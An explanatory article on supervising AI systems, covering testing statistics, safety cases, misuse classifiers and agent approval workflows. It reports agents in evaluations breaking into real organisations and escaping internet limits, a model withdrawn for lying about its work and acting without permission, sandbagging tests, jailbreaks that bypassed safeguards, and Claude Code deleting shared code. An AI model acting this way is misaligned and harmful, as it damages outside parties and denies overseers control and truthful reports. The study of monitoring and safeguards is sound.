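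Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity inside the company's network. Staff connected this to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, and OpenAI announced its involvement a day later.

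The obvious gap was that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not cover these evaluations, although they covered many of its frontier training runs and most internal use of coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made this estimate after improving the monitors with knowledge of what the agents had done.

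Better monitors might not have fixed the failure on 27 June. A tool raised an alert, and people investigated it, found the source and decided to let the test continue. Without a rule telling them when to stop, people might have made the same decision after another alert. The alert was real, so OpenAI's new 30-minute rule would require a pause in such a case if staff classed the alert as severe.

The test also gave the agents reasons to look elsewhere for answers. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them or limiting the time for each attempt would have required no new monitoring technology.

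In *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report that two employees emailed executives months before the attack to warn that nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing. They write that the executives ignored the warning in order to meet release deadlines. OpenAI responded that it takes reports about security seriously but needs to move faster.

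METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an independent analysis of the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excludes the sighting in May and the decision on 27 June, so the public account of those two events rests mainly on OpenAI's own investigation.

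### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Other companies besides OpenAI also lost track of their tests. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations that its staff had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest breach to April, about three months before the disclosure. The fuller text of Frenkel and colleagues' report in DT Next says that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge.

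A misconfigured sandbox is dangerous because everyone involved may believe that the model can only reach practice targets. Supervisors can reduce the risk by trying to break out of the sandbox before the test starts and by watching outgoing connections while it runs. OpenAI now cuts its training computers off from the live internet and has its strongest models continually try to escape. But in September, after OpenAI had begun tightening its controls, an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and asked a public chatbot questions.

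### Testing safeguards

Before release, testers switch the refusals and filters back on and try to get dangerous help from the model anyway. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Company leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. The company should not release a model rated High or above without adequate safeguards.

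The tests must include attackers as skilled and well funded as those the developer expects. When specialists at the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, they found one method that got past its safeguards on every malicious cyberattack request OpenAI had supplied. An average success rate is a poor measure of this kind of failure, because attackers don't choose their methods at random. Once one of them finds a method that works, others can repeat it. Even a low success rate may not protect anyone if attempts are cheap. At $10 an attempt, an attack that works 1 per cent of the time costs about $1,000 per success.

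### How much a clean record proves

Average rates are more useful for accidents, in which nobody is looking for the weak spot. Suppose a model goes through *n* tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the probability of that clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that would produce a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

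(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

After 300 clean tests, the failure rate could therefore be as high as 1 per cent. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would mean a million failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests, and the service could still have 100 failures a day. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the testers need about 4.7 million tests to reach the same assurance. An automated system could ask a chatbot 3 million short questions, but 3 million eight-hour agent tasks would take 24 million hours of running time.

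The calculated upper bound on the failure rate is also too low if the tests are too similar or the grader misses failures. Three hundred rewordings of ten questions may provide little more information than ten tests, and ten tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26 per cent. If the grader misses half of all failures, the upper bound doubles.

Running more tests doesn't help if they differ from real use. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and harness. If a developer ran 300,000 tests under those conditions without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be one in 100,000 runs. But if a researcher used the model without those instructions and that harness,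 the same evidence would be compatible with one failure in every 1,000 runs.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested, which is known as *evaluation awareness*. The research group Apollo Research examined this in GPT-5.5 by giving it a reason to underperform deliberately, which is called *sandbagging*. The context suggested that high scores might lead the developer to remove the model's abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly, but in 52 per cent of these runs its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as people intend. Apollo found no such signs in the comparison runs.

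Suppose a model behaved well whenever it recognised a test, and recognised 52 per cent of 300 tests. Only the other 144 clean results would be evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, and the upper bound on its failure rate there would rise from 1 to about 2 per cent. If it recognised all 300, its failure rate in use could be anything. Testers can make their tests more like real work and search the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there.

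### Safety cases

No single test result settles the question, so a developer has to combine several kinds of evidence. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated activity. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to decisions about both developing and releasing an AI system.

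A safety case for a training run might start from the claim that the run won't harm anyone outside the company. The developer could support this by arguing that the model is unlikely to attempt an attack, that the sandbox would contain an attempt, and that monitors would alert staff in time if the sandbox failed. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, such as behavioural tests, attempts to break out of the sandbox, and drills that measure how quickly staff respond. Writing the argument down makes its assumptions easier to challenge, for example by asking whether one fault could disable both the sandbox and the monitors.

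In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as AI becomes more capable. Training also changes the model that the safety case describes, so evidence from the start of a run may be out of date a week later.

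Under OpenAI's guidelines, as 卜 reports them, the training team writes a safety case, and a colleague then writes a dissent identifying possible flaws and giving a separate estimate of the risk. The team must respond to the dissent. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research head or vice-president, any one of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. A newly discovered problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

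That last rule would have mattered most in the Hugging Face incident. Staff responded to the alert on 27 June, so the automatic pause would not have applied. But the agents' message board and their earlier internet access had already disproved any claim that the sandbox isolated them, so that rule would have required a pause.

The safety case still depends on people being willing to stop. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but would also give board members and technical staff a veto, so that one level of management does not hold that power alone. He also wants blocked or abandoned attempts to count as incidents, and worries that a list of known risks will miss new ones. The dissent depends on employees feeling free to write it. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then published a letter urging it to protect open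 discussion of safety and to keep its models monitorable. The company said that they had broken rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

### Deciding on release

By November 2026 OpenAI had introduced safety cases and invited four outside groups to assess models during training. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before it reaches customers. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, with the board committee overseeing them.

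In late September, OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results. According to the Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

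Testing works well for finding this sort of problem because the behaviour is fairly common and the testers can compare the model with an earlier one. For example, if deception rose from 2 to 4 per cent of tasks, about 1,100 tests of each model would detect the difference four times out of five. Ruling out a one-in-a-million disaster would take thousands of times as many tests.

The decision shows that safety tests can change a company's plans, though OpenAI gave up relatively little in this case. It had launched GPT-6 Astra less than a month before, and it hopes to train future models from the same base as the cancelled version. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the decision normal and said the model would not have been good for users. A model that lies about its work is a poor product as well as a risk. A company would find it harder to hold back a model that customers loved but that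 might, very rarely, do something catastrophic.

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches before resigning, doubts that the company takes enough care. He complains that OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next and strengthens safeguards after problems appear, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

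Companies that show such restraint risk falling behind their competitors, and in late 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed common standards to reduce this disadvantage. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before its models pass each set level of capability. For the first level, it would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the models. OpenAI suggests setting the levels partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the standards.

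## Finding dangerous requests among billions of harmless ones

After release, customers rather than the developer choose the model's tasks. Supervisors have to find the few messages that could lead to serious harm among messages that are almost entirely homework and office work. Companies therefore screen every message with checks that use few resources, and run more resource-intensive checks only on the messages flagged by the first ones.

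### The checks, from sign-up to suspension

Supervision can begin before the first message, when the provider decides who gets an account and what they can do with it. A basic chatbot account may need little more than an email address, while the riskiest capabilities may require proof of identity and a stated purpose. Identity checks also make bans harder to evade, because a customer who had to show a passport can't easily sign up again under another name.

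The next check is the model's own training, in which developers teach it to refuse certain requests. Users sometimes try to trick models into answering anyway, which is known as a *jailbreak*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in a set of jailbreak tests covering cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent.

Classifiers separate from the model check requests, answers or both during a conversation. Because they are different programs, a trick that works on the model may not work on them. A fast classifier has to score every message without noticeably delaying the answer. If the score is high, the system can block the answer at once or *escalate* the case to a slower, more accurate reviewer, which may be another classifier or a person.

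Other checks happen after the conversation. Software searches an account's history for repeated flags, or for requests that look harmless separately but worrying together. Human investigators take the most serious cases, look for linked accounts and try to work out what the customer was doing. The company can then restrict or ban the account, and may warn victims or refer the case to the authorities.

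Few accounts reach that last step. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its cybersecurity rules. Its automated safeguards and investigators had identified them. The total amount of misuse is unknown, because nobody can count the accounts that escaped notice.

### Why most flags are false

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when dangerous messages are rare. Suppose a service handles 3 billion messages a day, of which one in a million, or 3,000, are dangerous. Suppose also that its classifier catches 95 per cent of the dangerous messages and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Each day it would produce 2,850 correct flags and about 3 million false ones, so only about one flag in 1,050 would be correct. If a person spent five minutes on each flag, the company would need about 31,300 reviewers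 working eight-hour days.

The share of messages that really are dangerous is called the *base rate*. If the base rate is *b*, the classifier catches a fraction *t* of dangerous messages and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of harmless ones, then the share of flags that are correct is

*bt* ÷ (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When dangerous messages are much rarer than false alarms, the share of flagged messages that are dangerous is close to *bt*/*f*, where *b* is the share of all messages that are dangerous, *t* is the share of dangerous messages that are flagged, and *f* is the share of harmless messages that are flagged. Raising *t* from 95 to 100 per cent would therefore change the reviewers' workload only slightly. Cutting *f* by a factor of ten would reduce it almost tenfold.

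Adding a second stage is a practical way to cut false alarms. Suppose a slower classifier checks everything the fast one flagged, and keeps 95 per cent of the correct flags and 0.5 per cent of the false ones. About 17,700 messages remain, of which about 2,700 are dangerous and 15,000 harmless. The company now needs about 185 reviewers, and about 15 per cent of the messages they read are dangerous. Together, the two stages catch about 90 per cent of the dangerous messages (0.95 × 0.95), so nearly 300 a day still get through.

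This calculation assumes that the two classifiers make their mistakes independently. But a nurse's question about a fatal dose might look suspicious to both for the same reason. If the second stage kept 5 per cent of the false flags instead of 0.5 per cent, the company would need about 1,600 reviewers. Similar judgement would help slightly with dangerous messages, because the second stage would tend to recognise those that the first had caught, and the two together would catch a little over 90 per cent of them.

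The catch rate is also harder to trust than the false-alarm rate. A company can estimate false alarms from ordinary traffic, but people who intend harm look for requests that the classifier misses.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for such a system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original design, in which one classifier checks the request and another checks the answer as the model writes it. The name comes from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. The researchers used this list to generate artificial training examples, and can revise it and generate more when a new threat appears.

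*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version added 23 per cent to the computation needed to run the model and refused 0.38 per cent of real traffic. On the imaginary service with 3 billion messages a day, it would refuse more than 11 million. It also read answers in isolation, and an answer may look innocent without the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an *exchange classifier*, which judges each part of the answer in the context of the whole conversation. It resisted attacks better but needed 50 per cent more computation.

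To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues first put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one, and later replaced the small classifier with a *linear probe*. A model produces many internal numbers, called activations, as it processes text. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. Since the model already computes the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. For one medium-sized model, they estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word doesn't set off an alarm.

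In the final system, the probe watches every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe and the classifier work better together than either does alone. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe and the classifier are therefore more likely than two classifiers to make up for each other's mistakes, and they come closer to the independence that the base-rate example assumed.

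Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, including their rebuilt version of the original design. They paid testers to look for a single attack that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it worked on more than five of the eight.

| System | Computation (original design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
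|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The saving in computation is large and easy to verify. The fall in refusals is smaller than a comparison with the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025 suggests, because the rebuilt original refused only 0.073 per cent of messages, against 0.05 per cent for the final system. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. On the imaginary service, with 3 billion messages a day, a rate of 0.05 per cent would mean 1.5 million refusals a day, nearly all of them harmless messages if one in a million is dangerous. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic during the month-long trial, which would be 165 million messages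 a day on the same service, so many that only software could review them.

The evidence on resistance to attack is weaker. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, but they would turn up one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. No tester found a method that worked on all eight questions against the final system. But experts outside the paid programme found such methods against the version with two separate classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

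Those counts also don't measure the share of attacks that a system blocks. The nearest figure comes from a test on about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attack attempts, in which a probe working alone missed about 1.4 per cent of attacks. Cunningham and colleagues say this kind of test may understate attackers' success. Stored attacks are also easier to catch than new ones, because nobody has adapted them to the defence.

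### Looking at accounts instead of messages

Several flags from one customer are stronger evidence of misuse than a single flag. Suppose the 3 billion messages come from 100 million accounts that send 30 each, and investigators open a case only when an account gets three flags in a day. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, about four harmless accounts in a million would reach three flags by chance, or about 400 a day. Someone who sent ten dangerous messages from one account would reach three flags about 95 per cent of the time, even if the classifier caught only half of such messages.

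In practice, false alarms are concentrated among certain users. A toxicologist who asks about poisons all day could trigger dozens, so many of the cases would involve specialists doing their jobs. An investigator has to consider what the requests mean together as well as how many there were.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers posed as security professionals doing defensive work and gave Claude, Anthropic's model, a series of technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while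 people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

Individual requests showed little sign of the attack, but the overall account activity was much more unusual. At the peak, the accounts sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any person could type. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days, its investigators worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The company also improved its cyber classifiers and began building tools for earlier detection.

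By the time the group was detected, it had already broken into a handful of its targets. At one technology company, the attackers had Claude search databases, extract data and sort it by its value to intelligence services. In one example from Anthropic's account, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness, exploit it and begin exploring the system, with two to ten minutes of human review during that time. At that speed, an investigator who opens a flagged case the next morning is too late to protect the first victim, but might still protect the other 29 targets.

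Account monitoring therefore limited the damage in this case but didn't prevent it. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long it ran unnoticed. The report also comes from Anthropic itself, which could see only what the attackers did with Claude.

The method has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals, now uses a similar method. Almost none of the misuse in the report, which ran from December 2025 to August 2026, involved Anthropic's most capable models. The company credits those models' stronger safeguards for the lack of cyberattacks using them, though attackers may also have found cheaper models good enough.

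### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Classifiers are built to detect dangers that people have already thought of. To notice a new kind of misuse, staff need a general idea of what customers are doing, but reading a random sample of private conversations is intrusive. Anthropic built a system called Clio to give its staff an overview instead.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how Clio works. A model reads each conversation and writes a short description of some aspect of it, such as what the user asked for, leaving out details that could identify anyone. The system groups similar descriptions, summarises each group, and drops groups with too few conversations or users, for instance fewer than 50 conversations. Another model then grades each summary for privacy, from 1 (contains names or other direct identifiers) to 5 (contains only general details). Staff might learn, without seeing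 any users' messages, that hundreds of people had started asking for the same sort of fake invoice.

Dropping small groups protects individuals, but it also hides the rarest dangers. If the 3,000 dangerous messages in the earlier example were split evenly among 100 kinds, each group would have only 30 messages, fewer than the 50 needed to appear. Clio is therefore better suited to spotting a new trend in fraud than one person trying to make a pathogen. Staff who see a worrying group also need another way to find the accounts behind it.

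The protections can fail too. *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details could survive several stages if the stages fail in the same way, and that a summary that names nobody could still reveal something sensitive about a community. Anthropic regularly audits the system for such failures. *CLIOPATRA* studies how to extract private information from such summaries, so customers can't assume the protections always work.

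### Restricted access to Astra's cyber skills

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity because it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. A criminal could use that ability to break in, but the people who maintain those systems need it to find the flaws first. Their requests may be word for word the same, so better classifiers couldn't tell them apart.

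OpenAI made its Astra model's responses depend on the customer. The public version can review code and repair flaws but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that only a handful of partners had access to the full capabilities at first.

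Wider access runs through Daybreak, a programme with two tiers. Blue is for defensive work such as investigating malicious software, and Red is for authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems and similar advanced research. According to OpenAI's help pages at the end of November 2026, customers with only Blue approval got the same safeguards on Astra as the public. Astra refused fewer requests from organisations with Red approval, and users enabled for Blue within those organisations could also get fewer refusals. Individuals couldn't apply for Red.

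An individual who wants Blue needs a paid plan, proof of identity and a physical security key, according to OpenAI. Organisations must describe their security work and may use Daybreak only on systems they own or have permission to test. They can't resell access or build it into products for their own customers. After approval, an administrator still has to switch Daybreak on for particular staff or projects, so most employees of an approved company still get ordinary refusals.

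A customer's tier can greatly affect how many requests a model answers. Before Astra's release, OpenAI measured how often its models would answer advanced requests that could serve either attack or defence. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 per cent of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0 per cent under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for Red customers, answered 95.0 per cent. Blue removed Sol's outer filters, so the small increase shows that the model's trained refusals were blocking nearly all of these requests.

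OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra refuses a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. This lets supervisors act on a suspicion that isn't strong enough to justify a ban. But a wrongly flagged user gets a less useful model and may never find out why.

Vetting confirms who applied for access, but someone else may be using it. In one case in Anthropic's 2026 report, criminals stole the key that a company's software used to access an AI service, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check on the rightful owner would not have stopped them. Physical security keys make it harder to steal access from Daybreak's individual users, and GPT-6 Cyber, a newer specialised model, accepts requests from an organisation's software only if they come from approved internet addresses. Neither measure would stop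 a vetted employee who decided to misuse their access.

OpenAI also has a financial reason to grant access. Fortune reports that the company considers defensive cybersecurity sales a critical source of revenue. Under OpenAI's rules, a purchase or contract doesn't guarantee access, but the company itself decides who qualifies.

### Requests split between accounts and companies

An attacker can evade the three-flag rule in the earlier example by sending one dangerous message from each of ten accounts, so that no account reaches three flags. Investigators can look for signs that the accounts belong together, such as a shared payment card or the same unusual instructions. For users it considers high-risk, OpenAI has extended its monitoring to cover more context than a single conversation. Identity checks also help, because ten verified accounts are much harder to obtain than ten email addresses.

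Spreading the work over several companies is harder to counter because each company sees only its own part. Anthropic and OpenAI could both run excellent monitors and see only routine programming. Companies can share what they learn, as Anthropic did when it passed information about GTG-1002 to industry partners, but this helps others recognise a group only after somebody has detected its campaign. Matching customers' activity between companies as it happens might catch more, but it would also create a joint record of what people ask several AI services, which many customers would reasonably refuse to accept. None of these measures cover someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer.

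### Legitimate research that looks dangerous

Biologists study how viruses spread to stop them, and security researchers write attacks to test defences. A classifier that blocks an honest researcher's work protects nobody and may leave a dangerous flaw unrepaired. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates from all the leading models. These refusals can deprive them of valuable help. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system that could let an attacker gain greater control of a computer.

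The operators of GTG-1002 told Claude they were researchers, which shows why a company can't simply trust such claims. Vetted access is better because somebody checks the claim outside the conversation. It works best for large organisations with a security department and a reputation to protect. A student or an independent researcher may do equally valuable work but have little to show an assessor.

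Vetting also goes wrong through ordinary administrative mistakes. OpenAI apologised to some Daybreak users after its own error forced them to verify themselves again, with no guarantee of regaining access.

Safeguards may need to be stricter for biology than for cybersecurity, since the release of a pathogen can't be reversed. According to WDBO, Anthropic has strengthened the safeguards in its latest models against biological research that could also help someone make weapons. Some honest researchers will lose useful help as a result, but that is easier to justify when one missed request could contribute to thousands of deaths than when the likely harm is a stolen password.

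### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and companies give them unpublished contracts. When use is supervised, software examines all of this and strangers sometimes read it. In the two-stage example, reviewers would open about 15,000 harmless messages a day, even though the system's false alarms are rare by most standards. People who know this may stop asking about things they have every right to discuss.

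The classifiers could also be used for a different purpose. Anthropic can change what its classifiers block by revising the constitution and retraining them, which helps when a new weapon threat appears. But a government that gained influence over such a company could have it add criticism of the government to the forbidden content. Some people already want such tools, since the misuse that Anthropic disrupted in 2026 included attempts to build systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents.

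Supporters of monitoring reply that a probe that scores a conversation is much less intrusive than a person reading it. Companies can also limit human review to a few grave dangers, delete records quickly and log every time an employee opens a conversation. These are good answers to the first worry if the company keeps to them. They don't remove the second, because the company can change its own rules and customers can't directly check whether it has.

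The privacy objection is strongest against broad monitoring for minor offences, because a company that searched for every breach of its rules would read far more private material to prevent far less harm. The objection is weakest when a company searches only for requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, since most people would probably accept a small chance that a stranger reads their message for that purpose.

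### Customers whose data the provider does not keep

Some business customers have a *zero data retention* agreement, in which OpenAI promises not to keep their requests or the model's answers after processing, or let its staff review them. A hospital or law firm may require this before using the service. Classifiers can still block a dangerous answer while the model is writing it. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing checks for these customers judge each interaction separately, while some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, as with GTG-1002, whose tasks were individually innocent.

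In August 2026, business customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). This let Anthropic's investigators review an account's recent history. That month, OpenAI began testing Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrowly defined safety signal. By November, OpenAI was instructing GPT-6 Cyber customers with zero data retention to check that they had set up the system.

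Staff will find it hard to act on a signal if they can't read the conversation behind it. In the two-stage example, about 85 per cent of the cases that reached reviewers were still false alarms, and the reviewers sorted them out by reading them. Without the messages, staff have to either restrict a customer based on an automated judgement that may well be wrong or ask the customer for an explanation. The customer could keep its own records and share them when a signal arrives. A company whose key a thief had stolen would have good reason to cooperate, but a customer who was behind the attack could delete the records or refuse to share them.

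## Supervising agents that act faster than people can review

A chatbot's dangerous answer does no harm until somebody uses it, which gives a filter or a reviewer some time to intervene. An agent can do harm directly, such as by deleting a company's customer records before anyone has read the command. One task may also take thousands of steps, most of them too dull to hold a person's attention.

Many of the mistakes come from agents doing more than the user wanted while working on the user's task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists several such cases from the company's incident log. Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software for a user, once misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of a project's code. It also uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to restructure a live database.

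An agent's actions may be dangerous only in combination, as with the separate requests in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, gives the example of an agent that reads, exports and then deletes data, which can amount to stealing the data and destroying the original.

### When a person can step in

Suppose a shop asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database. The owner could approve every action, approve a plan at the start, watch the agent and interrupt it, or check the work afterwards.

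Requiring approval for every action gives the owner a chance to prevent any mistake, such as deleting the old database before copying it. But the agent has to wait each time. The owner may face hundreds of requests, and each one shows only a fragment of the job.

A reviewer can approve an agent's plan with one decision and see how the steps fit together. People also seem to scrutinise plans more than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 per cent of its requests to take a single action. Some of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since users also notice when reading a plan that they asked for the wrong thing. The agent may also depart from an approved plan when it hits an unexpected error. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and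 Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Plan approval is safer if software compares each action with the plan and requests approval again when they differ.

With live monitoring, the agent keeps working while somebody watches. If it takes one action a second and the owner needs 20 seconds to notice a problem and press stop, it will take 20 more actions before it stops. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study by Anthropic in which experienced users approved fewer steps but interrupted more often. According to an unofficial summary on jc-aiwiki, use of automatic approval rose from 20 per cent among new users to over 40 per cent among the most experienced, while the interruption rate rose from 5 to about 9 per cent. The experienced users may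 have been watching more closely, or their agents may have gone wrong more often when left alone.

Reviewing the work afterwards takes the least time and lets the reviewer see the whole result. Nuro, one of Anthropic's customers, runs research agents overnight and has their finished code to review by morning. But reviewing afterwards can't prevent mistakes that people can't reverse, such as emailing a shop's customer list to a stranger.

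The shop can combine these methods. The owner approves the plan, the agent copies the records without further approval, the software requires approval before any deletion, and an employee compares the two databases the next day. Singapore's government guidance on agents similarly recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, when an agent behaves unusually, and wherever users have set their own limits.

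### The number of reviewers

Large numbers of agents make it impractical to approve every action. Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents at once, each takes ten actions an hour that deserve a review, and each review takes 30 seconds:

30,000 × 10 × 30 seconds = 9 million seconds, or 2,500 hours

The agents would create 2,500 hours of review work every hour, so 2,500 people would have to be reviewing at any moment. If each person worked 40 hours a week, the company would need 10,500 reviewers to cover all 168 hours of the week, before allowing for holidays.

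If software passed only 1 per cent of the actions to people, 25 reviewers at a time would be enough, and a staff of 105 could cover the week. The other 297,000 actions an hour would get only automatic checks. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, there would be 30 dangerous actions an hour. Reviewers would see one about every three hours if the software chose its 1 per cent at random, and the rest would go ahead. If the software chose well, reviewers might see most of the 30. The protection that reviewers provide therefore depends on how well the software chooses which actions to send them.

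Thirty seconds is also optimistic for reviewing anything longer than a familiar command. If reviewers needed five minutes to understand a change to a program, reviewing even the 1 per cent would keep 250 people busy. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

These figures assume that reviewers read what they approve. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in a reviewer's attention after many routine requests. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and it can affect even an alert reviewer.

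Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of its permission requests according to an earlier Anthropic post, and 97 per cent according to one from August 2026. A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of careless review, because most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, about 48 per cent of active users of the command-line version had created rules that in practice let Claude run almost any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

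Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

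Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six of the commands it allowed, so also requiring their approval would have raised the number blocked to 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects, though, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own files. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to replace manual approval. It says business customers who use the automatic check complete about 25 per cent more code changes.

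Its evidence from real use also supports the automatic check, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. Users mostly chose the method themselves, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

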